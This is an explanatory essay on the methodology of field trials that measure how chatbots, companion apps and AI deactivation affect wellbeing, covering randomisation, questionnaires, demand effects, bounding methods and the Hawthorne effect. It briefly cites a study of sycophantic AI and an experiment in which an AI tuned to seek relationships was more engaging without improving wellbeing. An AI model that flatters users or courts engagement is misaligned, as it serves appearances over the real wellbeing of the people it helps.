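# Demand effects, novelty and other biases in field trials of AI and wellbeing

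## What a wellbeing trial of an AI system measures, and what can distort it

In a wellbeing trial of an AI system, researchers give people a chatbot, companion app or other AI product, or take one away, and measure whether those people feel better or live better than they otherwise would have. Most recent trials have followed between a few hundred and two thousand volunteers for two to six weeks, and they rely heavily on participants' answers to questionnaires. The answers alone don't show whether a score rose because the AI helped or because the participant wanted to please the researchers, liked the attention, needed the money, expected to feel better or enjoyed having something new on their phone.

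Wellbeing trials test several kinds of AI product. Therapy chatbots deliver exercises and conversation meant to improve mental health. Early ones such as Woebot and Wysa followed scripted rules, while newer ones such as Therabot run on large language models (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026). Companion apps offer a simulated friend or partner. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants talked to one such app, Replika, over 21 days while a comparison group played word games. General assistants are all-purpose AI systems that people also consult about their lives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) divided 1,400 US adults into four groups, three of which discussed personal problems with an assistant twelve times in three weeks.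 Agents act on a person's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), copies of the company's AI model Claude bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. Deactivation trials instead have people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a single day.

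### How a randomised trial works

Cachia and colleagues' trial of Flourish, a phone app built around a wellbeing chatbot called Sunnie, has all the standard parts. Three of the six authors work for the company behind the app or hold shares in it. In autumn 2024 they recruited 486 students at three US colleges and randomised them, meaning that chance decided who received the app. The students who received it formed the treatment arm and had instructions to use it at least twice a week. The rest formed the control arm. Both arms filled in a survey at the start, called the baseline, and again after two, four and six weeks. Any measurement after the baseline is a follow-up, though many researchers keep that word for a survey some time after the treatment has stopped, such as the one Zhao and colleagues sent two weeks after their participants could use AI again.

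Students who would choose to download a wellbeing app probably differ from those who would not. They may be lonelier, feel more hopeful about technology, or have more free time. Random assignment spreads these differences across the trial arms, including differences nobody measured, and any remaining imbalance tends to shrink as the sample grows.

A trial needs a control arm because people change over time even without the intervention. Loneliness fell in both arms of the Flourish trial as the semester went on, so comparing app users only with their earlier selves would have made the whole decline look like an effect of the app. Mindfulness held steady among students with the app and fell among those without it, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown no effect. People who sign up at a low point also tend to drift back towards their usual level whatever the researchers do, which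 is called regression to the mean. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, a medical trial, lists regression to the mean and the natural course of a condition among the factors that together produce the change seen within a single arm.

Wellbeing scales run from 0 to 10, 0 to 12, 0 to 25 and so on, which makes raw points hard to compare between trials. Researchers therefore divide by the standard deviation (SD), the normal spread of scores between people:

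effect in SD units = (average in treatment arm − average in control arm) ÷ SD

Some researchers use final scores in this formula. Others, including Zhao and colleagues, use each arm's change since baseline, which also removes any chance difference between the arms at the start. At week six, the students with Flourish scored 1.09 points higher on a scale of pleasant feelings, or 0.33 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the app scored higher than about 63% of the students without it. The same paper reports a standardised coefficient of 0.04 for the same outcome. That coefficient describes how the two arms diverged over successive surveys and is on a different scale, so comparing it with another trial's final difference would be misleading.

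Papers usually report an effect with a 95% confidence interval. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts for chance in who was assigned to which arm, but not for bias.

Cachia and colleagues analysed every student in the arm to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not the student opened the app. This is called analysis by assigned arm, or intention-to-treat analysis. Use varied widely, averaging 3.49 days a week with an SD of 3.46. Comparing only the keen users with the whole control arm would bring back differences that randomisation had spread evenly, because students chose how much to use the app. The same problem applies to abstinence. Of the 263 people in Zhao and colleagues' two-week arm who completed the final survey, 214 fully kept to the ban, and they may well have less need of AI than the others. Analysis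 by assigned arm estimates the effect of offering a product, which is usually weaker than the effect of using it. It also needs answers from everybody, and it cannot by itself make up for participants who stop replying.

Students in the Flourish control arm were on a waitlist, so they kept whatever support their college already offered and did not have the app during the trial. A waitlist shows what happens to people who do not get the app, but the two arms differ in much more than the app's content. Cachia and colleagues accept that some of their results may be explained by perceived support or by demand characteristics, which are cues that suggest to participants what results the researchers expect. Some trials have no arm without AI. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues compared ways of talking to a chatbot, such as text and voice,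 without a group that abstained. Such a trial can rank the versions but cannot show that any of them is better than having no chatbot.

### What the questionnaires ask

*Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guideline from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) mainly for national statistics offices, divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. Life evaluation is a considered judgement of one's life, affect is how one feels at a particular time, and eudaimonia is a sense that one's life is worthwhile and that one is competent and free. AI trials often also measure loneliness and symptoms of depression or anxiety, and ask participants to rate the product.

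The table gives one question for each main measure. The mood and life satisfaction questions use wording from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), and ONS's *Measuring loneliness* (2018) recommends the loneliness question. The symptom question comes from the PHQ-4, a four-item screening tool that the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) recommends. The product question is a typical example.

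| Measure | Sample question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the product | How satisfied are you with this app? | 0 to 10 |
| Mood | Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday? | 0 to 10 |
| Life satisfaction | Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays? | 0 to 10 |
| Loneliness | How often do you feel that you lack companionship? | Three options, from "hardly ever or never" to "often" |
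| Symptoms | In the last two weeks, how often have you felt down, depressed or hopeless? | Four options, from "not at all" to "nearly every day" |

Measures of mood and symptoms overlap in content and differ mainly in the period they cover. Nearly everyone has a sad day, but sadness on most days of a fortnight suggests a risk of depression, and the two-week questions are meant to detect this. Answers about "yesterday" are also noisy because any one day may be unusual, and the OECD advises against using its own module of such questions in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Trials reduce this noise by asking often. Zhao and colleagues, for example, sent eleven daily surveys as well as the longer ones.

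Loneliness is an unwelcome gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. It is not the same as being alone, so a trial can lead someone to meet more people without making them less lonely. Some people are reluctant to admit to being lonely, so ONS suggests asking three questions that avoid the word "lonely" before one that uses it, and leaving the word out of the introduction. ONS got different results when it tested the reverse order. The OECD similarly warns against placing wellbeing questions straight after emotional ones. Question order is a problem in AI trials with a waitlist because only one arm can answer questions about the app. If those questions come before the wellbeing scale, the two arms reach the scale in different frames of mind.

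Why not just ask people whether they like the product? It is certainly easier. amandango, in *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, proposes that users rate each interaction as soon as it ends, with questions such as "How did this interaction make you feel?", on the grounds that data covering many years would be ideal but are hard to get. The trouble is that liking and wellbeing come apart. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They had adjusted the AI to be more or less eager to form a relationship with the user, and they measured each kind of outcome separately. On 100-point scales, participants found the eager versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the reserved ones, though no more helpful. Their mood after a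 conversation was about 2.5 points better. On emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference after a month was 0.00 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, differed by a statistically insignificant 0.04 SD. Someone who had asked only about engagement would have picked the eager AI as the better one for people. (The comparison is between versions of an AI, so it leaves open whether a month with either is better than a month with neither.)

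Satisfaction ratings can fail to reflect how well a service performed. In Project Deal, a strong model bargained for some employees and a weaker one for others. When both models sold the same item, the stronger one got $3.64 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. But participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 for the strong model and 4.06 for the weak one, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant an even deal. Anthropic concluded that the people with the weaker agent had not noticed their disadvantage.

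### Three ways a result can mislead

Even a well-chosen question can give a misleading answer. What has gone wrong falls into one of three classes:

(a) Answers change while feelings do not.

(b) Feelings or lives really change, but the AI is not the cause.

(c) The AI really causes the change, but the change does not last or does not hold for other people.

Biases in a wellbeing trial have different practical consequences. If only a user's questionnaire answers change, the user gains nothing. A $100 payment that improves someone's mood does benefit them, but it could have done so without any AI. If someone enjoys two weeks with a new companion app, the app has benefited them, but those two weeks are weak evidence that the benefit would last a year.

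| Influence | Main class | When it fits another class |
|---|---|---|
| Demand effect: participants respond to what the study seems to expect | (a) They report the improvement they think the researchers want | (b) They act on the guess, for instance by phoning friends, and feel less lonely |
| Hawthorne effect: observation, attention or questioning changes people | (b) Regular check-ins make them feel cared for | (a) Repeated surveys change how they use the scale |
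| Free-money effect: cash, gifts or free access from the study | (b) The money eases a difficult month | (a) Gratitude makes their ratings kinder |
| Expectancy effect: belief that the treatment will work | (b) Hope itself improves their mood | (a) They read an ordinary good day as progress |
| Differential attrition: the arms lose different people | (b) The remaining groups differ for reasons unrelated to the AI | (c) The AI helps those who stay and would not help those who left |
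| Self-selection: those who join, comply or stay are unusual | (c) The benefit is real for volunteers and absent in others | (b) Analysts compare willing users with everyone else |
| Novelty effect: a response to newness that fades with use | (c) The app cheers people up until they are used to it | (b) Any new app would have done the same |

Attrition is the hardest bias to classify because it can distort the results without changing anyone's answers or feelings. If the unhappiest people in one arm stop replying, that arm's average rises even though everyone in it feels the same as before. Attrition belongs mainly in (b) because the difference between the remaining groups is real but comes from who stopped replying.

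It is less clear whether expectancy should count as a bias. Ordinary users also believe in the products they choose, and if that belief makes them feel better, the improvement is real. Someone deciding whether to keep an app may care only about that improvement. A university deciding whether to buy the app for 20,000 students has more reason to ask what caused it, since a walking club with an equally convincing leaflet might help as much. Trials are usually designed to answer the university's question by isolating the specific effect, which is the part of a change that comes from the feature under test rather than the circumstances of the trial. What counts as specific therefore depends on the feature. In a trial of a companion chatbot, the chatbot's attentive manner may be the feature under test, but attention from the research team is not.

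Each of these influences can bias results in either direction. In a deactivation trial, the people who give up AI receive the unusual instructions, the larger payment and the sense of doing something healthy, so the influences that make a chatbot look beneficial in one trial can make going without it look beneficial in another. Zhao and colleagues paid up to $80 for two weeks without AI and $5.71 for one day. People who expect chatbots to make them lonely may also feel lonelier when researchers assign them one.

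### A worked example

Suppose a company tests a new companion chatbot on lonely adults, and chance decides who gets it. Those who do also receive a weekly message from the research team and a gift card for each week they complete, and the researchers tell them that the app helps people feel connected. The waitlist arm fills in two surveys. After four weeks the chatbot arm is ahead by 0.50 SD. The trial and all of its figures are invented, and no real dataset would reveal the parts so neatly:

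0.50 = 0.08 (demand) + 0.10 (attention) + 0.05 (money) + 0.12 (expectancy) + 0.05 (novelty) + 0.10 (lasting specific effect)

Of the reported gain of 0.50 SD, 0.08 is a change in participants' answers without any change in their wellbeing. Another 0.27 is real improvement caused by attention, money and expectancy, not by the chatbot. The chatbot caused the remaining 0.15, but a third of that will fade as it becomes familiar. The lasting benefit is therefore 0.10 SD, a fifth of the reported gain. If scores are normally distributed, a gain of 0.50 SD puts the average user above 69% of the waitlist group, and a gain of 0.10 SD puts them above 54%.

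Randomisation worked perfectly in this trial but removed none of the first five terms. It balanced the characteristics people had when they were assigned, such as age, income and loneliness. The five unwanted terms all arise afterwards, because people assigned the chatbot also get the messages, the gift cards, the hopeful story and the novelty of a new product. The trial therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of this whole bundle, rather than of the chatbot alone. An influence cancels only if it is equally strong in both arms. Randomisation cannot ensure this, but the company could have equalised the payments, for instance, by giving both arms the same amount.

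A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the long-term effect. With 500 people in each arm, the confidence interval would run from about 0.38 to 0.62, and with 5,000, from about 0.46 to 0.54. Both intervals exclude the effect of 0.10 that a long-term user would get.

The sum rests on the assumption that each part would be the same size if the others were absent. Researchers make the same assumption in drug trials when they subtract the improvement in the placebo arm from the improvement in the drug arm to get the drug's effect. *Are we drawing the right conclusions from randomised placebo-controlled trials?* discusses an argument by Kirsch and colleagues that the drug and placebo effects don't logically have to add. The assumption can matter a lot, because Kirsch and colleagues observed that if the effects do add, the pharmacological effect of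 antidepressants must be quite small.

Pain researchers can use a balanced placebo design to test whether a drug's effect and the effect of believing you received it add together. The design varies what people receive independently of what researchers tell them they are receiving. In *Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects*, Lund, Vase and colleagues (2014) used it on 48 healthy volunteers, who received painful injections of salt solution into a jaw muscle, along with either the anaesthetic lidocaine or a placebo. Their main hypothesis was that the combined effect of drug and belief would be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. If so, subtracting the placebo response from the drug response makes the drug look weaker than it is.

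The combined effect of a chatbot and a user's belief in it could be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In the example, the expectancy and lasting specific terms together come to 0.22. Suppose the app works by suggesting small exercises, and only people who believe in it do them. Belief without the app might then have an effect of 0.12, and the app without belief only 0.02. The remaining 0.08 appears only when the two occur together, so it can't be assigned to either one. Alternatively, belief and the app might both lift the same low mood, so that a person already cheered up by hope has less room to improve. The app alone might then have an effect of 0.18 and belief alone 0.12, while their combined effect is still 0.22. In both cases, a trial that gave both arms equal hope would find a specific effect of 0.10 (0.22 minus 0.12), although a sceptical user would gain 0.02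 from the first app and 0.18 from the second.

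## Demand characteristics: reporting what the study seems to want

In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people who take part in an experiment try to work out its purpose. They look for clues in the recruitment advert, the instructions and the staff's behaviour, and decide what the researchers expect. Then, wanting to be good subjects, they act in a way that confirms that expectation. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, explain that this worries experimenters because it offers an uninteresting alternative explanation for almost any result that matches the prediction.

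Participants in a trial of an AI companion can guess which result the researchers would like. The researchers advertise for people who feel lonely, give them an app that offers company, and ask the same loneliness questions every fortnight. Someone who has had an ordinary month can easily change an answer from "often" to "sometimes" to please them.

Orne's account needs both a guess about the aim and a wish to help. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, put the two into a formula. A participant chooses the answer *a* that gives the highest value of

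U(a) = v(a) + φ × E[h] × a

The first term, v(a), peaks at the natural answer, the one the participant would give if the researchers' wishes didn't matter. h is +1 if the researchers want a high answer and −1 if they want a low one. E[h] is the participant's best guess at h, between −1 and +1, and φ is how much the participant cares about pleasing the researchers. Since φ and E[h] are multiplied, the demand effect disappears if either is zero. A participant who has no idea which answer the researchers want will answer naturally, and so will one who knows and doesn't care. A negative φ describes someone who prefers to go against the researchers' wishes.

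### Telling demand from its neighbours

Other influences, such as social desirability, can produce the same questionnaire answers as demand. Social desirability is pressure to give the answer that society approves of, such as denying loneliness, whatever the researchers hope to find. If this pressure is equally strong in both arms, it cancels out, whereas demand usually differs between arms because they receive different clues. Usage varies, and a post on the World Bank's development blog uses "social desirability bias" for telling researchers what they seem to want to hear and "experimenter demand" for cases where this changes with treatment.

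Politeness to the person or company providing a product can bias answers even when participants have no idea what the study is testing. For example, a student may rate a wellbeing app kindly because the friendly people who built it are asking. Politeness probably affects product ratings more than mood scales, and it should shrink when somebody unconnected with the product asks the questions.

Expectancy is the bias that is hardest to separate from demand. A participant who believes the app will help may actually feel better, while one who only wants to oblige the researchers may report an improvement without feeling any. If both kept a diary that no researcher would read, only the first would record an improvement. Trials have no such diary, and one line in an advert, such as "this app helps people feel connected", can produce both effects at once.

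### Putting bounds on demand

A trial's reported effect therefore includes the difference in demand between its arms:

reported effect = true effect + demand in treatment arm − demand in control arm

Nobody can observe the last two terms directly. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's idea is to create demand on purpose, in both directions, and see how far the answers move. Suppose a trial of a chatbot measures life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Just before the final survey, the researchers tell a random half of each arm that they expect high answers, and tell the other half that they expect low ones. The averages, which are invented, come out like this:

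| Arm | Told to expect low answers | Told to expect high answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Control | 6.3 | 6.7 |

If the hints push at least as hard as any clue in the trial itself, the chatbot arm's natural average lies somewhere between 6.6 and 7.2, and the control arm's between 6.3 and 6.7. The true effect is smallest when the chatbot arm sits at the bottom of its range and the control arm at the top, and largest in the reverse case:

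lower bound = 6.6 − 6.7 = −0.1

upper bound = 7.2 − 6.3 = 0.9

So the chatbot might raise life satisfaction by nearly a point, have no effect, or do slight harm. The width of the bounds, 1.0, is the sum of the two arms' sensitivities to the hints (0.6 and 0.4). To get a single figure, a researcher can compare people across the two arms who received the same hint. The difference is 0.5 among those told "high" and 0.3 among those told "low", which averages 0.4. De Quidt and colleagues show that this average approximates the true effect if the hints leave participants in no doubt about what the researchers want and shift answers about equally in both directions.

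The bounds rest on three assumptions. First, participants who comply with a hint must, on average, outweigh those who defy it. Second, each hint must tell participants more about the researchers' wishes than the trial's own clues do; otherwise it can't reverse a guess that points the other way. Third, a hint must not change the natural answer. This third assumption may fail in a wellbeing trial, because telling people that you expect them to feel better may make them feel better. Giving the hint only at the final questionnaire, after weeks of using or avoiding the AI, reduces this risk, though the hint could still briefly improve their mood.

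De Quidt and colleagues tried the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, using eleven standard tasks from economics, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing a small sum or pressing keys for pay. In the weak hint, the researchers said they expected people shown these instructions to give, invest or work more (or less) than they normally would. This was honest, because the instructions included the hint and the researchers did expect it to work. In the strong hint, they said participants would do them a favour by choosing more (or less). With weak hints, the "more" and "less" groups differed by 0.13 SD on average and by 0.29 SD in the most sensitive task. With strong hints, the average difference was 0.6 SD and the largest was 1.06 SD.

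When the same people did a task without a hint and then with a strong one, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not move and only 5% went the other way. It is harder to establish whether weak hints are strong enough, because natural behaviour can't be observed. De Quidt and colleagues compared their hints with five earlier studies of giving. Four varied participants' anonymity, and one, in Sierra Leone, varied whether a white foreigner was in the room. Those changes cut giving by about 21% on average. The gap was 17% with weak hints and 42% with strong ones, so weak hints roughly match the average study but would be too weak for the more extreme ones.

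How much 0.13 SD matters depends on the size of the effect being tested. Paying people for key presses raised their effort by between 0.67 and 0.75 SD after allowing for weak demand, so pay clearly works. Effects on wellbeing are usually smaller. The Flourish students' lead of 0.33 SD in pleasant feelings would have bounds of 0.20 and 0.46 if each arm were as sensitive to demand as the average task and the reported figure were midway between the bounds. On the same assumptions, an effect of 0.10 SD would have bounds of −0.03 and 0.23. These calculations use sensitivities measured in games about money, and a mood scale could be more or less sensitive to demand.

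### Little demand in online surveys

Mummolo and Peterson put the same worry to the test in political science and found almost nothing. They repeated five well-known survey experiments with more than 12,000 Americans. One, for example, tests whether people are more willing to let a white supremacist group hold a rally after reading an article that stresses free speech. Before each experiment, chance decided whether participants learned its purpose. The quantity of interest was a difference between two differences:

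(treatment − control, among people told the hypothesis) − (treatment − control, among people not told)

If participants help researchers whose aims they know, telling them the hypothesis should increase the treatment effect. On average, it made no detectable difference. In one of their five surveys, Mummolo and Peterson gave different people opposite hypotheses, each with a plausible reason, and this made no difference either. They then offered 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, the bonus raised one treatment effect by 14 percentage points and another by about 5. It had no effect in samples from a commercial survey company.

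One reason is that many participants never guess the hypothesis correctly. Without any help, 33% picked it from a menu of six or seven, where blind guessing would give about 15%. Telling participants the hypothesis raised the share by only 14 points in one experiment and 19 in another. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses a related objection from Sood, who has studied the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk and suspects that demand looks harmless in these experiments because so many participants are not reading. Mummolo and Peterson also treat inattention as one of the things that protect a survey from demand, but it does not protect surveys whose participants pay attention.

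Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 2,254 people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, they report that learning the hypothesis changed what people thought the study was about, but not their behaviour, judgements or attitudes. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the field in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design is normally enough to deal with them. By contrast, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which pools 252 effects from 52 studies, finds that stating or hinting at the hypothesis moves answers towards it by 0.21 SD on average (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), though the effects vary widely.

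The reassuring evidence may not carry over to a wellbeing trial that lasts for weeks, because both factors in the formula are likely to be larger there. Someone in a survey experiment sees one version of one page and cannot know what the other version said. Someone who has spent two weeks with a companion app, or without ChatGPT, knows exactly what the researchers changed and can tell from the questionnaire what they hope it affected. Inattention also gives less protection, since people who follow instructions for two weeks are presumably reading them.

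Participants may also be more eager to help when they have more contact with researchers. *More experimenter demand effects*, another post on the World Bank's blog, notes that participants in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments played for trivial sums, never met the researchers and had no future benefits at stake. In a field trial, people may deal with staff repeatedly, receive something valuable and suspect that their answers will affect what they get next. The post cites its author's finding that businesses in one such programme overstated their employment to the government. It also cites a trial of cash payments linked to school attendance in which families overstated attendance, and did so more in the control group, so this bias can shrink a measured effect as well as inflate it.

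Another difference is that field trials ask the same questions repeatedly. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that asking people the same question before and after a treatment does not bias the result through demand effects, and many researchers now cite them to justify doing so. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly professional survey-takers. A trial that asks about loneliness five times in a month is even further from those conditions. But faking steady improvement over five surveys takes some effort, and an anonymous participant has little to gain from it.

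The online experiments therefore make a large demand effect unlikely in a remote trial with adults from a recruitment website, but they can't exclude a small one. Mummolo and Peterson estimated that if quick-witted participants were in fact giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, an effect of 18 percentage points might appear as 21. Trials of AI and wellbeing often look for very small effects, and Mummolo and Peterson warned that a bias of this size could matter in such studies.

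### Two weeks without AI

The deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues is a good test case because its effects are small, its participants knew what they had given up, and it has some behavioural data to compare with their answers. Between May and July 2026 the researchers recruited 625 people on Prolific who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Of these, 84.4% used it most often for productivity rather than company. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for fourteen days in the treatment arm and one day in the control arm. The extension also checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, which includes messages sent from a phone or another computer.

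Zhao and colleagues chose a one-day control partly to reduce demand effects and partly to keep dropout similar in the two arms. If the control arm had carried on as usual, only the treatment arm would have given something up for the study. With a one-day ban for the control arm, people in both arms give up AI and answer the same surveys, so they can form the same guess about the study's aim. The design does less to equalise how strongly that guess influences their answers, because someone on day twelve of a ban has a stronger reason to report some result than someone who went without AI for a day last week.

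The table gives the main differences between the arms. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the longer ban had no effect.

| Outcome (longer ban compared with one day) | Difference in SD | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.05 |
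| Loneliness, two weeks after the ban | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Emotional state, two weeks after the ban | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Self-reported time using AI, two weeks after | −0.43 | below 0.001 |
| Logged time on ChatGPT, two weeks after | −0.11 | 0.80 |

Emotional state, general psychological wellbeing and working time did not differ significantly during the ban either. The effect on loneliness may not have grown over time. The later estimate is larger than the first, but their confidence intervals overlap heavily (roughly −0.19 to −0.01 for the first and −0.30 to −0.03 for the later one). The later estimate is also based on fewer people, as 442 of the 625 answered that survey.

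Zhao and colleagues attribute the result to displacement, in which people who cannot ask an AI ask somebody else and benefit from the exchange. In written comments, 7.7% of responses mentioned turning to people for help or contact that participants would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. The early rise in socialising also statistically accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness, but both were self-reported, so any demand effect would affect both.

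Demand effects of an ordinary size would be enough to produce the whole result. If one treated participant in five reported loneliness half an SD lower than they felt it, and nobody in the control arm did, the arms would differ by 0.10 SD. With weak-hint sensitivities of 0.13 SD in each arm, the bounds around the reported effect would run from −0.23 to 0.03 SD and include zero. However, several of the findings fit this explanation poorly.

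The flat result for emotional state is some evidence against a demand effect. Zhao and colleagues preregistered predictions for both mood and loneliness, so a participant trying to confirm them should have reported improvement in both. However, a participant who noticed the many questions about seeing people might have guessed that the study's aim was purely social. When treated participants were asked openly how their social lives had changed, 42.3% of their responses described little or no change and 8.8% described worse or mixed interactions. A group trying to please the researchers would have reported improvement more often. The gap between the arms in daily social contacts also widened as the ban went on. Displacement predicts this because new habits take time, whereas a participant who had guessed the aim could have exaggerated from the first day. Still, participants may also get a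 clearer idea of the aim as the questions are repeated.

The figures on later AI use are more troubling. Two weeks after the ban ended, treated participants reported much less AI use than the control arm, including 0.43 SD less time. ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference between the arms in minutes, messages or sessions. We would expect this mismatch if demand led people who had recently given up AI for a study to underreport their use. If their real use had returned to the control arm's level, displacement could explain the lasting fall in loneliness only through friendships or habits that formed during the ban and continued after it.

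The mismatch could have other explanations. Only 326 people chose to share their records, and they may differ from those who did not. The records cover ChatGPT, whereas the survey asked about AI use, so someone who cut back on other assistants would report a reduction that the records don't show. Memory is also unreliable, and someone who has just spent two weeks noticing every urge to open ChatGPT may sincerely believe the habit has gone.

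Above all, the logged estimate is imprecise. A difference of −0.11 with a p-value of 0.80 implies a confidence interval from about −1.0 to 0.8, which includes the self-reported −0.43. The logs are therefore too noisy to confirm or refute the self-reports on time. The session count looks more precise, but its printed adjusted p-value is lower than the unadjusted one, which the adjustment method cannot produce, so it can't resolve the question either. A better test would be to compare reported and logged use within the same 326 people, to see whether treated participants understated their use more than control participants did.

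Demand effects probably contribute to the loneliness result, but the trial cannot show how much. Displacement remains plausible, because participants' answers are more selective than they would be if participants were only trying to please the researchers.

In the deactivation trial, demand effects would most likely make AI look worse. Participants who are paid to give up ChatGPT and then asked about loneliness and friends will probably guess that the researchers suspect AI of isolating people. If they report less loneliness to oblige the researchers, AI will look more harmful than it is. In the Flourish trial, the same wish to please would have made the app look better than it is. Correcting for demand would move both results towards zero, so the objection applies to both kinds of trial. But the direction of the bias depends on what participants guess as well as on the trial's design. OpenAI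 helped fund the payments in the deactivation trial, though it had no role in the design or analysis, and a participant who knew about the funding might have guessed that the researchers hoped to find ChatGPT harmless.

### Remedies and where they fail

Demand effects arise when participants guess the hypothesis and want to help the researchers, so a remedy can target either the guess or the motive. Neutral recruitment makes the hypothesis harder to guess. An advert can describe "a study of technology and daily life" rather than "a study of how AI affects loneliness", and both arms can receive the same description of the aims. The instructions still have to tell people to use an app or to avoid one, so neutral wording hides the hypothesis better than it hides the treatment. Readers also need to see the wording to judge it, but Klein and colleagues found that the methods sections of experiments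 in two leading psychology journals usually gave little or no information about likely sources of demand.

Researchers can go further and disguise the study's purpose by scattering loneliness items among questions on sleep, news and work, or by inventing a cover story. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study of racial attitudes whose participants were told it was about "people and places in the news", and another in which a key question appeared only in the final survey. Holding back a question until the end would deprive a wellbeing trial of the earlier measurements needed to track change. Cover stories involve deceiving participants, who are sometimes in distress, and Mummolo and Peterson think the deception is often unnecessary in online surveys. A disguise can also fail without anyone noticing, because participants who miss the true hypothesis may act on a different one.

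Researchers can weaken participants' wish to help by separating the people who provide the treatment from those who ask the questions. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in the supplementary material for *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency*, describe doing this in a German basic income trial that gave 107 people a monthly payment for three years. An outside company ran the surveys, and the instructions said that questions about feelings had no right or wrong answers. The researchers also checked for demand effects afterwards. If recipients were praising their lives to promote basic income, they should also have expressed more support for the policy than the control arm did. On a scale from 1 (full support) to 4 (full opposition), recipients averaged 1.93 and the control arm 1.96, with no real difference between them. Researchers running an AI trial could do a similar check by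 asking, for example, whether schools should restrict chatbots.

The test is easy to run but detects only one motive. Recipients who wanted to thank the donors, or to make the project look worthwhile, could exaggerate their happiness without changing their answers about politics. Bohmann and colleagues add that the effect on satisfaction with income shrank over time while the effects on purpose in life and satisfaction with work grew, a pattern that a constant wish to please would not produce. This is better evidence because participants would need an elaborate theory of the study to fake that pattern.

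Behavioural outcomes can be measured without a questionnaire. A phone can log calls and messages, a club can count attendance, and a chatbot's records can show how long people used it. Such data guard against false reports, but participants may still act on their guess about the study's purpose. If someone phones more friends because the study seems to be about friendship, the phone log accurately records a demand effect. Loneliness cannot be logged, so behavioural measures can support self-reports but not replace them. They also need to cover nearly all participants and be precise enough to reveal a discrepancy with the questionnaire. The ChatGPT records in Zhao and colleagues' trial did not meet these requirements.

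The simplest check is to ask participants at the end what they think the researchers wanted to find. If hardly anybody guesses correctly, demand can have little effect on the results. If many do, their answers are easy to misread, because someone who truly feels less lonely may infer from the improvement that the study was about loneliness. Comparing correct and incorrect guessers within each arm would also undo the randomisation, because the treatment can affect who guesses correctly. Mummolo and Peterson avoided this problem by giving people two unrelated experiments and using their guesses about the first to group them before the second. The treatment effect was 6 percentage points larger among those who had guessed correctly, but the difference was not statistically significant. A wellbeing trial could do something similar with a short unrelated task at baseline, though people who guess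 the aim of one study are often poor at guessing the next. The correlations between pairs of Mummolo and Peterson's experiments ranged from −0.02 to 0.36.

Bounds measure demand instead of trying to prevent it, and de Quidt and colleagues recommend them for field trials that rely on surveys. But the method needs a large sample. Splitting the 500 people who finished Zhao and colleagues' final survey into the four groups it requires would leave about 125 in each. Before any correction for baseline scores, chance alone could then shift each bound by about 0.25 SD in either direction, more than twice the effect on loneliness. A version that needs fewer people repeats a few questions at the very end with a hint attached, so that each participant's answers can be compared with and without the hint. In de Quidt and colleagues' games, this gave much the same sensitivities as separate groups. That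 may not hold for loneliness questions, because people who ticked "sometimes" five minutes ago may feel foolish ticking "often" now. If so, the bounds would be too narrow and would understate the demand that built up over the previous weeks.

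## The Hawthorne effect: being observed and questioned

The Hawthorne effect is a change caused by being observed, attended to or questioned, and is named after a telephone factory near Chicago. The effect can occur even in people who don't know what a study is testing and don't want to please anyone.

### The factory and the legend

Between 1924 and 1933, researchers studied workers at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works. In the first and most famous experiment, they changed the lighting and recorded output. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the lights were dimmed, so the workers must have been responding to the attention. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) traces the name to a 1953 textbook and notes that researchers now mostly use it to explain unexpected or disappointing results after the fact.

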